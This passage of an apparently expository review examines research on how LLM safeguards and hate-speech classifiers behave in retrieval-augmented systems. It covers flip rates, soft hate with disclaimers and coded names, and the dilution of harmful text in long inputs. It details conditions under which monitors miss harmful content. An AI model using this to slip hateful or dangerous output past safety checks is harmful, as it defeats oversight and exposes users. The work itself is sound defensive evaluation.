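The gains were smaller on the full task, which is to sort posts into four kinds of hate speech or "not hateful". Calabrese and colleagues built a benchmark for this task called TARGET, with eight tests of more than 1,000 synthetic posts each. The tests use targets or expressions that don't occur in U-PLEAD, or put known ones in new contexts. For Gemma and a Llama model of similar size, replacing three quarters of the real training posts with balanced ones raised average scores from 46–47% to 49–50%. Training only on balanced posts was worse than this mixture in every case.

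The paper's summary describes TARGET as about 8,000 manually validated posts, but the paper reports checking 100 posts from each test. An expert judged 76.25% of those posts to be correctly labeled. Wrong labels limit how high any model could score, but the models scored far below that limit.

These failures matter for documents because hate speech should be easier to detect in a single sentence. In "The Varn should be driven out", the target and the demand are next to each other, and the grammar shows who the demand is about. With the two documents about the lower town, a classifier first has to connect the demand to the Varn, then recognise the result as hateful, although it has probably never encountered that target with that demand. A classifier that fails at the second step in one sentence will also fail across two documents. It may still fail there even if it passes the single-sentence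 test, because that test doesn't require the first step.

### Hostility that the reader has to infer

Some hateful messages leave their conclusion unstated. In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) study what they call soft hate speech, which makes a case against a group in reasonable-sounding language. One example combines a general claim, that groups which increase crime harm the community, with a claim that a particular group increases crime in the town. The reader is supposed to conclude that the group should be expelled. As in the Varn documents, two statements have to be combined, but this case is easier because both are in one message and one is already an accusation against a group.

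The researchers took 4,745 hateful posts from earlier collections and used language models to write three softer versions of each. The first argues for the same conclusion without stating it. The second also replaces the group's name with a coded reference, and the third turns the argument into a social-media post with disclaimers and no explicit name. The table shows the percentage of posts that twelve models flagged as hateful, averaged by type.

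| Models | Original post | Unstated conclusion | Coded name | Disclaimers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hate-speech classifiers | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5-mini | 87.3 | 53.1 | 33.9 | 37.2 |
| Four smaller LLMs | 91.1 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 26.5 |
| Three LLM safeguards | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| All twelve | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

General-purpose LLMs with a moderation prompt did better than the specialised safeguards on most versions of the posts. The smallest safeguard, Llama Guard 3 with one billion parameters, flagged 71.2% of the original posts but 0.6% of those with disclaimers. Su and colleagues tested only small safeguards, with one to four billion parameters, so a larger one might do better.

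The benchmark's main test contains no harmless posts, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. This makes Qwen3Guard's results hard to interpret. It flagged 57.9% of the original posts but 70.8% of those with coded names. The paper attributes the increase to sensitivity to coded references, but it could also come from a general tendency to flag vague text about groups.

A score of 100% isn't a realistic goal. When three annotators checked a sample, a majority could infer a hostile position in 85% of the posts with an unstated conclusion, but in only 64% of those with disclaimers. A classifier that agreed with them perfectly would therefore score about 64% on the posts with disclaimers, the hardest version. An average of 21.2% is well short of that, but some of the posts counted as misses are ones that people didn't find hateful.

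In the most informative experiment, the researchers supplied the missing intermediate conclusion, such as a statement that the group harms the community. Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller LLMs, then flagged 92.4% of the posts with disclaimers, up from 23.0% without the addition. They conclude that the models' main difficulty is reconstructing the argument, and that they can recognise the hostility when it is stated explicitly. This seems plausible, but the added statement is itself an open accusation against a group, so the model may have responded to that statement alone.

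Either explanation supports the earlier point that a safeguard checking a RAG system's response has an easier task once the chatbot has stated the inference explicitly.

### Background knowledge as extra input

If classifiers lack the knowledge to interpret a post, an operator might supply it. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write a short background note on each of 21,480 tweets from known hate groups. About 33% of the tweets were implicitly hateful and 5% explicitly so. The prompt didn't mention hate speech, to avoid giving away the answer. An embedding model then turned the text into vectors, and a small classifier made the decision.

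Without any background, the classifier's F1 was 0.72, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes. Appending a background note to the tweet raised it to 0.73. Turning the tweet and the note into separate vectors and giving the classifier both raised it to 0.75. An older method that looked up names in Wikipedia lowered it to 0.70, so extra text doesn't always help. On misogynous memes, which the researchers converted to text, separate vectors raised the score from 0.79 to 0.85.

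The three-point gain is modest, and the difference between the two ways of adding the note may matter more for RAG. The average tweet had 17 tokens and the average note 78, so the tweet made up less than a fifth of the joined text. Brook and Markov had expected that the longer note might dominate the joined vector. Their result fits this expectation, though a two-point difference is weak evidence. A RAG system joins its documents similarly, and each document usually makes up an even smaller share of the text.

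Even the best version introduced new errors. It missed 158 hateful tweets (3.6% of the test set) that the classifier had caught without background. Many were short and openly hateful, and adding a neutral explanation seems to have made them look descriptive. It also wrongly flagged 187 harmless tweets (4.4%) that the classifier had passed before. One warned about what joining a far-right group does to a person's life. The background note explained the group's ideology, and the classifier apparently counted it against the tweet's author.

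### Harmless text that looks hateful

Context can also make an offensive text acceptable. Brook and Markov describe an experiment by Menini and colleagues in which people relabelled Twitter posts with the surrounding conversation in view. The share they considered abusive fell from 18% to 10%. A classifier, however, performed worse when it also received the relevant posts from the conversation.

One reason may be that classifiers give a lot of weight to the names of groups. Shen and colleagues replaced the words of each text one at a time and measured how much the score changed. The most influential word for each of Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate was "gay". In the replication, Perspective at its new thresholds correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hateful and wrongly flagged 508 others. These numbers are too large to come from either set of generated texts, so they presumably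 describe the human posts. In one harmless text that classifiers flagged, the writer called gay people awesome and was glad to be gay. Becker and colleagues suggest that the cause is the word's history as an insult. The problem disappeared at the original thresholds, so the weight given to the word and the choice of threshold both contributed.

Reclaimed slurs are a harder case of the same problem. The word is a slur, and only the speaker and setting make it acceptable, but the chunk of text a classifier reads may not show either.

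Better recognition of hostile expressions can even make classifiers more likely to flag posts that reject hate. One test in TARGET consists entirely of posts that mention something hateful and reject it, so the correct label is always "not hateful". Calabrese and colleagues tried two versions of Gemma on it. One classified each post as a whole, and balanced training raised its score from 59.4% to 70.6%. The other first marked the target and the hostile expressions, and a fixed rule then derived the verdict from the marks. Balanced training helped this version find more of the hostile expressions, but it didn't reliably detect that the author rejected them, and its score fell from 75.8% to 63.2%.

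## Tests that add retrieved documents to a safeguard's input

Adding a background note of a few dozen words turned some of a tweet classifier's correct verdicts into wrong ones. An LLM safeguard in a RAG system may receive much more added text. She et al. measured how often a safeguard changes its verdict on a question or a response when it also receives the documents retrieved for the question.

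### The flip rate

The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven existing test sets. For each question, they retrieved five passages from almost 28 million English Wikipedia passages. Their retriever, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and doesn't use embeddings. Five safeguards then judged each question twice, once alone and once together with its five passages.

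The five safeguards were versions 2, 3 and 4 of Llama Guard, plus GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, two open general-purpose models from OpenAI. The researchers turned the OpenAI models into safeguards by giving them Llama Guard's instructions. All five used the same list of 16 harms, which groups hate with harassment, discrimination and violence in a single entry. The study used only the verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe", so it has no separate result for hate speech.

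To test output checks, the researchers gave eight language models the questions along with the documents and collected 54,179 responses. Each safeguard judged every response twice, once with only the question and once with the question and its five documents. The response was the same both times, so any change in verdict had to come from the documents.

The flip rate (FR) is the share of cases in which the two verdicts differ. If *g* is the safeguard's verdict, *T* is the joining function from earlier, and *N* is the number of questions, then

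FR = (number of questions *x* for which *g*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*T*(*x*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ))) / *N*.

For output checks, the comparison is between *g*(*x*, *y*) and *g*(*T*(*x*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ), *y*), where *y* is the response.

Suppose a safeguard is given ten harmful questions and blocks eight. With documents added, it lets through two of those eight but blocks one of the two it had missed. Three of the ten verdicts have changed, so the flip rate is 30%, although misses have risen only from two to three.

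The flip rate compares a safeguard's verdicts on the same text with and without the retrieved documents, so an operator could calculate it on real traffic without paying annotators to decide which verdict is correct. But it doesn't show whether either verdict is correct, so a safeguard that calls every text safe has a flip rate of zero even though it detects no harmful content.

The flip rate also counts every change in a safeguard's verdict as a fault. She and colleagues assume that a general-purpose safeguard should judge the question or the response, whatever the documents contain. This is reasonable when the documents are harmless, but not when they carry the harm. If a safeguard passes a question about the lower town and then correctly blocks it once the two Varn documents are attached, its flip rate still goes up.

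*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) uses almost the same calculation to measure how well models used as safety judges respond to information. The added text briefly explains terms that the judge probably can't interpret, such as regional words or words newer than its training data. The explanation doesn't change the correct label but may help the judge reach it, so a judge that never changes its label may be ignoring useful information. The same number can therefore indicate stability or rigidity, depending on the added text.

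The title of the first version of the study by She and colleagues was a question about whether RAG makes guardrails "unsafe". The later title uses "brittle", which better describes what a flip rate measures.

### Which verdicts changed

On average, adding the documents flipped 10.9% of verdicts on harmful questions and 8.4% of verdicts on responses. The safeguards ran at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's output, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the flips.

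For the questions, the direction of the flips can be calculated because every question was harmful, so "unsafe" was always the correct verdict. The average share of missed questions rose by 7.3 percentage points. If *a* is the share that became misses and *b* is the share that stopped being misses, then *a* + *b* = 10.9 and *a* − *b* = 7.3, so *a* is 9.1 and *b* is 1.8. About five in six flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

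Flip rates varied widely between safeguards. GPT-oss-120B was the most stable on questions, flipping in about 3% of cases, followed by GPT-oss-20B, Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 2. Llama Guard 4, the newest of its family, flipped in 24% of cases. Each new version of Llama Guard also missed more of the harmful questions than the one before, even without documents.

The stability ranking was very different for responses. GPT-oss-20B went from second best to worst, with flips in about 15% of cases. The order of the three Llama Guards reversed, making version 4 the most stable of them. An operator who picked a safeguard for its stability on questions could therefore get one that is unstable on responses.

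The responses had no ground-truth labels, so the researchers hand-labelled a sample of 200 flips, 40 per safeguard. The table gives the number of flips that turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Safeguard | Responses to harmful questions (of 30 flips) | Responses to harmless questions (of 10 flips) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 17 | 9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10 | 8 |
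| Llama Guard 4 | 24 | 7 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 22 | 4 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 23 | 3 |

In total, 127 of the 200 flips (63.5%) changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, a smaller share than for the questions. For Llama Guard 3, the documents corrected twice as many verdicts on responses to harmful questions as they made wrong. With only 30 such flips, the true share that made a verdict wrong could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 51%. Of all the flips, 46.5% went from safe to unsafe, so the documents didn't simply make the output checks more lenient.

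### Documents, questions and responses

One document was enough to cause most of the instability. For GPT-oss-20B, the flip rate on responses was 12.4% with one document and 15.5% with eight. For the other safeguards, adding more documents raised it by only 0.7 to 1.5 points. In this experiment, the safeguard was always given the harmful question or the response to judge, and the documents were a distraction. Long inputs cause further problems when a safeguard has to find a harmful passage inside them.

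Relevant documents usually changed safeguards' judgments more often than irrelevant ones did. When the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with random ones, flip rates on responses fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points for every safeguard except GPT-oss-120B. The researchers suggest that safeguards can more easily ignore text on an unrelated subject. The effect on questions was mixed, and Llama Guard 4 flipped more often with random passages. Replacing BM25 with Contriever, a retriever that uses embeddings, lowered most flip rates, but many flips remained.

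Verdicts on harmless questions were no more stable than verdicts on harmful ones. Adding documents flipped about 14% of the verdicts on 1,569 questions from two collections designed to catch safeguards that block too much. Llama Guard 4 had the fewest flips this time. A plausible reason is that documents mostly push its verdicts towards "safe", which can't change the verdict on a harmless question it already passes. The two GPT-oss models, which had missed the fewest harmful questions, wrongly blocked the most harmless ones, so much of their apparent stability on harmful questions may come from strictness.

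These rates are probably higher than an operator would see in ordinary traffic. The harmless questions in the test are meant to sound harmful, so many of them should be close to the threshold, where a small change in the input can change the verdict. Adding a Wikipedia article about railways is unlikely to change the verdict on a question about train times.

Flip rates also depended on the answering model. Responses from Gemma-7B, an older Google model, gave Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 their lowest flip rates and GPT-oss-20B its highest. The researchers have no explanation for this. An operator who replaces the chatbot should test the safeguard again, even if the safeguard and the documents stay the same.

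### Two attempts at a remedy

When the researchers let the GPT-oss models reason for longer before answering, the flip rate of GPT-oss-120B fell by about 0.5 points on questions and 1.5 points on responses. GPT-oss-20B ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in around 20% of cases, so the researchers left that model out of the results. Longer reasoning also makes every check slower and more expensive.

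The safeguards' instructions were also rewritten to warn that the input may contain retrieved documents, which the safeguard should ignore. This lowered the flip rate of three safeguards on questions and of all five on responses, again by small amounts.

Better instructions might well lower the flip rate further, but the flip rate doesn't measure how much harmful content the safeguard would miss as a result. A safeguard that perfectly followed an instruction to ignore the documents would never flip, but it would also miss every hateful paragraph and every harmful combination in them. If an operator wants the documents ignored, leaving them out of the safeguard's input is more reliable and takes less compute than telling it to disregard them. The operator therefore has to choose between a safeguard that can use the documents but makes some errors because of them, and one that never receives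 them.

### The case for checking only the response

The obvious way to avoid these flips is to check the response with only the question, without the retrieved documents. A harmful passage that the model leaves out of its answer never reaches the user, so blocking the answer because of that passage would be a false alarm. The safeguard also doesn't have to combine the documents itself when the model has already done so in its response.

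The response also contains information that the prompt lacks. A harmful prompt followed by a refusal, for example, is a safe exchange. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tests how much seeing the response helps classifiers trained to judge whole exchanges. Given only the prompt, their precision was 0.46 to 0.49, so more than half of the exchanges they blocked were safe. Adding the response raised their F1 scores by 0.12 to 0.17, to between 0.65 and 0.70, which still leaves many errors. Their training put them at a disadvantage when they received the prompt alone, which may explain part of the gain.

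Those errors matter more in a RAG system if retrieval leads the answering model to produce more harmful responses. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found this in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, which tested 11 models on over 5,000 harmful questions. The share of unsafe responses from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% without retrieval to 9.2% with it. A response check that missed 30% of unsafe responses would therefore let through about 28 per 1,000 harmful questions with retrieval, compared with about 1 without it.

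Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) report in *RAG-Safety-Bench* that 94.7% of the retrieved documents were safe. This average counts against harmful documents, the natural explanation, but doesn't quite rule them out. If each question came with five documents and the unsafe ones were scattered at random, about 24% of the questions would have had at least one unsafe document. Separating the possible causes requires controlling which documents the model reads.

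### Four kinds of documents

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested five open models on 346 harmful questions whose answers can be found in Wikipedia. They used four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. Because they supplied the documents directly, a poor retriever couldn't make a model look safe by failing to find the answer.

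The table shows the percentage of questions for which a model gave the specific harmful information requested. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each response with a reference answer, and it agreed with human annotators on 95–96% of a sample of 100.

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
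| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Every model was far more likely to answer a harmful question when given a document that contained the answer. This happened with ordinary encyclopedia articles, so an operator can't assume that a collection is harmless because nobody has tampered with it. Some of the Wikipedia passages in the flip-rate study may also have contained answers to the harmful questions, so the description of them as benign needs qualifying.

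The table shows how accurate the answers were, which is not quite the same as how harmful they were. To measure harmfulness, the researchers used three safeguards, Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard, and counted a response as unsafe if at least two of them flagged it. All five models gave unsafe responses most often when they had a document containing the answer. With related documents, three models gave unsafe responses about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi gave them slightly more often than without documents, but its rate was still very low.

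Qwen was the exception. With related documents that didn't contain the answer, its output was still clearly more harmful than with no documents. It refused one question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. When given related ones, it noted that they lacked the information, then answered from its own knowledge. So safe documents can lead to unsafe output, as An and colleagues had found, but in this experiment the effect was pronounced in only one of five models.

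The wording of the prompt may have kept the effect small. Indira Saravanan and Fraser told the models to answer using only the documents, whereas the template of She and colleagues also allowed a model to use its own knowledge. A model that follows the stricter instruction can say little when the documents lack the answer. This would also help explain why random documents gave the safest results, since many of the refusals in that condition cited missing information. Such a refusal is weak evidence of whether the model is willing to help, and the model could answer once someone adds a document with the missing information.

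The test with random documents also doesn't show whether length alone worsens a safeguard's performance. In the one example the paper gives in full, the random documents total about 8,300 characters, while the related documents total about 33,900.

Both studies tested the models that write the answers, and the newer study used small ones, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Only 33 of the newer study's 346 questions concern hate speech or hate crimes, and none is a request to write hateful text. The results are evidence that retrieval can make unsafe responses more common, but they are weaker evidence of this effect for hate speech in particular.

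### What a response check still misses

The three safeguards in Indira Saravanan and Fraser's experiment all checked responses, but they often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two. Llama Guard flagged 15.5% of all responses to questions about hate speech, ShieldGemma 16.5% and WildGuard 25.0%. For questions about fraud, ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% and the others about 15%, presumably because none of the four policies used with ShieldGemma covers fraud.

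Averaged over all models and conditions, about 24% of the responses contained the harmful information requested, but even a majority vote of two out of three flagged only 17.4%. At least 28% of the responses with that information therefore passed, even if the vote flagged no others. Some may have deserved to pass. Among such cases, the researchers found descriptions of historical events and nonviolent crimes that the safeguards probably should have flagged, and answers that gave the techniques requested under a disclaimer about educational purposes. The disclaimers in soft hate speech had a similar effect on classifiers.

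A response check also comes too late if the system can act, for example by sending an email, before it finishes its answer. Checking the response is no easier when it leaves the hateful conclusion unstated.

The operator could include the documents when the safeguard checks a response, to give it context for judging that response, but 8.4% of verdicts flipped in the experiment when the documents were added. This might be acceptable if the operator ran the check both with and without the documents and sent only the disagreements to a person. At the experiment's rate, that person would review about 84 of every 1,000 responses, and would not see harmful responses that the safeguard passed both times.

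## Tests that place one harmful passage in a long input

To test whether a safeguard can find a harmful passage hidden in a long input, researchers take texts with known labels and surround them with harmless text. In the flip-rate experiment by She and colleagues, by contrast, the documents were only a distraction.

### One labelled text in up to 32,768 words

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) built a benchmark called SafetyNIAH, short for "safety needle in a haystack". They inserted about 15,200 short texts, labelled safe or unsafe in 17 existing test sets, into Wikipedia text. The total length ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. The labelled text appeared at the beginning, at the end, or at one of three points in between, and the surrounding text was either random or on a similar subject. To keep the surrounding text harmless, the researchers scored every Wikipedia passage with several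 safeguards and dropped any that at least one flagged.

They tested 13 safeguards, which the paper counts as 15 because two of them have both a strict and a loose setting. The table shows the percentage of unsafe texts that each of eight safeguards flagged, and the average for all 13. For the two safeguards with two settings, the figures are for the strict one.

| Safeguard | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
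|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83.0 | 77.5 | 70.1 | 32.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5 | 25.1 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| WildGuard | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 0.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 13 | 76.0 | 63.7 | 44.9 | 25.1 |

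The second column is probably the most relevant to RAG, since five passages of the size She and colleagues used come to at least about 800 words. The choice of safeguard matters a great deal at that length, where Llama Guard 3 had lost 28 points and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard only two.

Average recall on unsafe texts fell with each increase in length, though not for every model. One of NVIDIA's Nemotron safeguards, for example, flagged 17.1% of them at 4,096 words and 25.1% at 32,768. Verdicts on safe texts changed little on average, so longer inputs mainly made the safeguards more likely to call unsafe texts safe. Some of the worst results came from answers that the software couldn't read. At the greatest length, WildGuard gave such answers in about 40% of cases, and the researchers counted these as errors.

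Safeguards found unsafe texts at either end of the input more often than in the middle. For prompts, the difference was 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384 words. For responses, safeguards found unsafe texts most often at the beginning, at every length. In a RAG system, the order of the retrieved documents could therefore affect whether the safeguard catches a hateful one.

Detection was 2 to 4 points better when the surrounding text was on a similar subject than when it was random. The researchers suggest that related text keeps the model sensitive to risk. This should help slightly in RAG, where a retriever selects documents on the same subject. When chat logs, computer code or Chinese text replaced the Wikipedia text, average recall for six of the safeguards still fell by 33 to 41 points between the shortest and longest inputs.

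### Dilution and length

Adding harmless text makes the input longer and the harmful share smaller at the same time, so either could cause the misses. Chen and colleagues separated the two effects with a second set of 8,800 inputs that are just as long but filled entirely with copies of the unsafe text.

On the repeated texts, average recall fell from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768, a loss of 17.9 points. With harmless text as the filler, the loss was 50.9 points. If the effects of length and dilution add up, length accounts for about a third of the second loss and dilution for the rest. However, repeating a text gives the safeguard many chances to detect it, which could hide some of the effect of length.

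*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in whether chatbots refuse to translate hateful text. Repeating the text to make the input longer had little effect on four of the six models tested. The other two became more likely to produce a harmful translation when the input came close to the maximum length, Llama 2 by up to 8 points and Llama 3 by up to 21.

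Mixing the hateful text with harmless text had a larger effect than length did. The researchers joined ten pieces of about 100 tokens each and varied how many were hateful. Four of the models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, produced harmful translations 29 to 49 percentage points more often when one piece in ten was hateful than when all ten were. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated nearly everything in either case. The test measured whether the translating models refused, not whether safeguards flagged the text, but it is separate evidence that dilution matters more than length.

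### What changes inside the safeguards

A safeguard's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, assign a weight to each token in the input. Each head's weights sum to 1, so harmless tokens take some of the weight that would otherwise go to harmful ones. Chen and colleagues measured this in six safeguards. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of attention on the unsafe text fell to between a fifth and a third of its original value.

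The model's internal score for "unsafe" also fell relative to its score for "safe". The researchers compared the six models at eight lengths and controlled for length. Attention to the unsafe text still correlated with the gap between the two scores at 0.65, and the gap correlated with recall at 0.83.

The researchers found that 5% of the attention heads carried between 28% and 52% of the attention on the unsafe text. Correlations can't establish that lost attention causes the misses, so they also multiplied by eight the attention that a small set of specialised heads gave to the unsafe text. This raised recall by 6.4 points on inputs of 8,192 words or more, while doing the same with randomly chosen heads didn't help. The specialised heads contribute to detection, but boosting them recovered only a small part of the loss.

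Hiding everything except the unsafe text had a larger effect, raising recall on the same inputs from 47.8% to 70.2%. When the researchers instead left only an equal amount of harmless text visible, the safeguards still returned "unsafe" 24.0% of the time. Those verdicts look like false alarms, so some of the correct verdicts on long inputs may also have depended little on the harmful passage.

### Picking harmful sentences from a list

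In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked models to list the harmful sentences in an input by number. This is harder than blocking the input, which a safeguard can do without identifying what is wrong with it. The models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which are general-purpose language models, not trained safeguards. Each model received a definition of the harm, a short example and a numbered list of sentences.

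Ghorbanpour and Fraser mixed harmful and harmless sentences at random to fill inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens, and made 128 inputs for each setting. They took the sentences from three collections: toxic comments, offensive posts, and the tweets from hate groups that Brook and Markov used. Harmful sentences made up between 5% and 50% of the input, although the paper's summary gives 1% as the lower end. At 5% of 600 tokens, the harmful part is about one average sentence, so this setting is close to a test with one hidden passage. Most of the other settings contain several harmful sentences.

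When Llama-3 judged the hate-group tweets one at a time, it caught 89% of the hateful ones, partly because it labeled 71% of all the tweets hateful, when the true figure was 38%. In long lists, the share of sentences it flagged was much closer to the true share, but it caught fewer of the harmful ones.

All three models scored their highest macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences, when about a quarter of the input was harmful. Above that share, precision and recall for harmful sentences kept improving. But macro-F1 levelled off or fell because the models also flagged more of the harmless sentences, which lowered the F1 score for harmless sentences.

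The researchers suggest that the models have a built-in prior for how common harmful content is, but some of the pattern comes from how macro-F1 is calculated. Suppose a detector catches 70% of harmful sentences and wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones, whatever the mixture. Its macro-F1 still rises from 0.61 when 5% of the sentences are harmful to 0.76 at 25%, and then only to 0.77 at 50%. The peak at a quarter is therefore weak evidence of a prior. The change in recall is better evidence that a small harmful share makes detection harder, because recall doesn't depend directly on the mixture.

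In another test, the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to 200 sentences in total. Recall and precision both fell. Precision would fall anyway because there are more harmless sentences to flag by mistake, but the fall in recall is a sign of dilution.

The models did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third of the list and worst when they were in the last third. The exception was Mistral, which did slightly better with the middle third on two collections. In SafetyNIAH, by contrast, models usually did well when the harmful content was at the end of the prompt. The tasks are different enough to explain the disagreement, but an operator shouldn't assume that any position other than the beginning is favourable.

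Open hostility was easier to find than implied hostility in long lists, as it was in single messages. When judging tweets one at a time, Qwen caught 89% of the explicitly hateful ones and 69% of the implicit ones. The lists consisted of unrelated sentences, so they lacked the clues a real document would provide but also didn't require following an argument. Real documents could therefore be harder or easier.

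### One hateful text among three news articles

Of Chu and colleagues' experiments, the one closest to a RAG system used 94 hateful texts, which averaged about 276 tokens and were written by a language model without safety training. The researchers placed each text second among four pieces, and the other three were harmless news articles of 250 to 350 words. The hateful text made up roughly a fifth of the input. A safeguard inspected the input either whole or in chunks of up to 300 words. If it found nothing harmful, a chatbot translated the input into Chinese.

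The paper reports how many harmful translations the chatbots produced, but not how many inputs the safeguard caught. Each harmful translation means the safeguard missed an input, and it may also have missed inputs that the chatbot then refused. The translation count therefore gives only an upper limit on the safeguard's detection rate. The table uses the results for Qwen3, the chatbot that refused least.

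| Safeguard | Harmful translations, text alone | Harmful translations, whole input | Harmful translations, chunks | Highest possible detection, whole input | Highest possible detection, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5 of 94 | 88 of 94 | 32 of 94 | 6% | 66% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0 of 94 | 92 of 94 | 16 of 94 | 2% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 of 94 | 74 of 94 | 3 of 94 | 21% | 97% |
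| Moderation API (OpenAI) | 0 of 94 | 5 of 94 | 1 of 94 | 95% | 99% |

These limits should be close to the true rates for the four-piece inputs. Qwen3 produced a harmful translation of at least 92 of them, so its own refusals can hide only about two more misses.

When three news articles were added to the input, Llama Guard 2 missed almost every hateful text that it had caught when the text was tested alone. Splitting the input into chunks restored most of the detection, and nearly all of it for Llama Guard 3. The two older versions still missed far more texts in chunks than when the texts were tested alone. A likely reason is that the input wasn't split at the boundaries between texts, so a chunk could contain part of a news article as well as the hateful text, or only part of the hateful text.

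OpenAI's Moderation API did much better on whole inputs, but the comparison favours it. The researchers kept only texts that the API had flagged, so a perfect score on the texts alone was almost guaranteed. That selection doesn't explain why the API also caught about 95% of the same texts when they were placed among news articles. The paper's introduction says that the detection rate of all four safeguards fell by at least 25 points, which doesn't fit these results for the API.

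The inputs in Chu and colleagues' experiment were about 1,100 words long, close to the 1,024-word inputs in SafetyNIAH. Llama Guard 3 caught about 21% of unsafe texts in their experiment, compared with 37.7% in SafetyNIAH. The harms and the task differ, but both results suggest that Llama Guard 3 is unreliable on a combined input of ordinary size. Chu and colleagues included no harmless four-piece inputs, so their experiment doesn't measure how many false alarms chunking causes.

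### The cost of chunking

Chen and colleagues tested a version of chunking that cuts the input into segments of 64 to 512 words without overlap, checks each one, and blocks the whole input if any segment is unsafe. This amounts to max pooling. With 128-word segments, the average F1 score of six safeguards rose from 40.2% to 77.4% on 32,768-word inputs. The gain was smaller on 1,024-word inputs, from 73.8% to 79.9%, and on 256-word inputs chunking lowered the score slightly.

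The researchers therefore chose the method based on the input's length. The safeguard first checks the whole input, and if it labels the input "unsafe", that label is final. Otherwise, the system looks up the best segment size for that length and type of input in a table, which may instead indicate that no further check is needed. The researchers filled in the table using 70% of the labelled texts and tested it on the rest. The average F1 score rose from 64.9% to 82.0% without retraining.

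The false-alarm rate also rose, from 16.9% to 29.4%. The next table shows how this rate depends on the number of segments when the segment size is fixed.

| Input length | False alarms, 64-word segments | False alarms, 512-word segments |
|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 21.8% (4 segments) | 14.2% (1 segment) |
| 1,024 words | 30.8% (16 segments) | 16.6% (2 segments) |
| 4,096 words | 44.3% (64 segments) | 22.2% (8 segments) |
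| 32,768 words | 75.5% (512 segments) | 34.9% (64 segments) |

The safeguards blocked three quarters of the longest harmless inputs when these were split into the smallest segments. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% per added segment is enough to produce this increase.

Ordinary documents would probably cause even more false alarms, because the researchers built the surrounding text from Wikipedia passages that none of their filtering safeguards had flagged. However, many of the texts labelled safe come from tests designed to provoke false alarms, which raises the baseline rate. An operator would have to measure the rate on the documents they plan to screen.

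The benefit also varied between safeguards. Over five tests, the length-dependent method raised Llama Guard 3's scores by an average of 26 points, but it raised Qwen3Guard's by only 2 and left PolyGuard's about the same. Two of the five tests contain only harmful inputs, so a method that flags more inputs, harmful or not, scores better on them than it should. On the longest inputs, the extra checks take up to 2.9 times as much computation as a single check.

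A second remedy leaves the input whole and changes the attention heads that respond most strongly to unsafe text. Before a head's raw scores become weights, the system divides them by a number below 1, which shifts weight towards the tokens that already score highest. This raised the average F1 score to 76.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 21.9%, and required at most 1.8 times the computation. The method requires less computation than chunking and causes fewer false alarms, but it catches less harmful text. It also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with a commercial service such as OpenAI's.

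### Training on long inputs

Developers can also train a safeguard on longer texts. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter safeguard that the software company ServiceNow trained on data including texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The company tested it on 4,326 records of AI agents at work, which contain user requests, reasoning steps and calls to other software, and can also be up to 32,000 tokens long.

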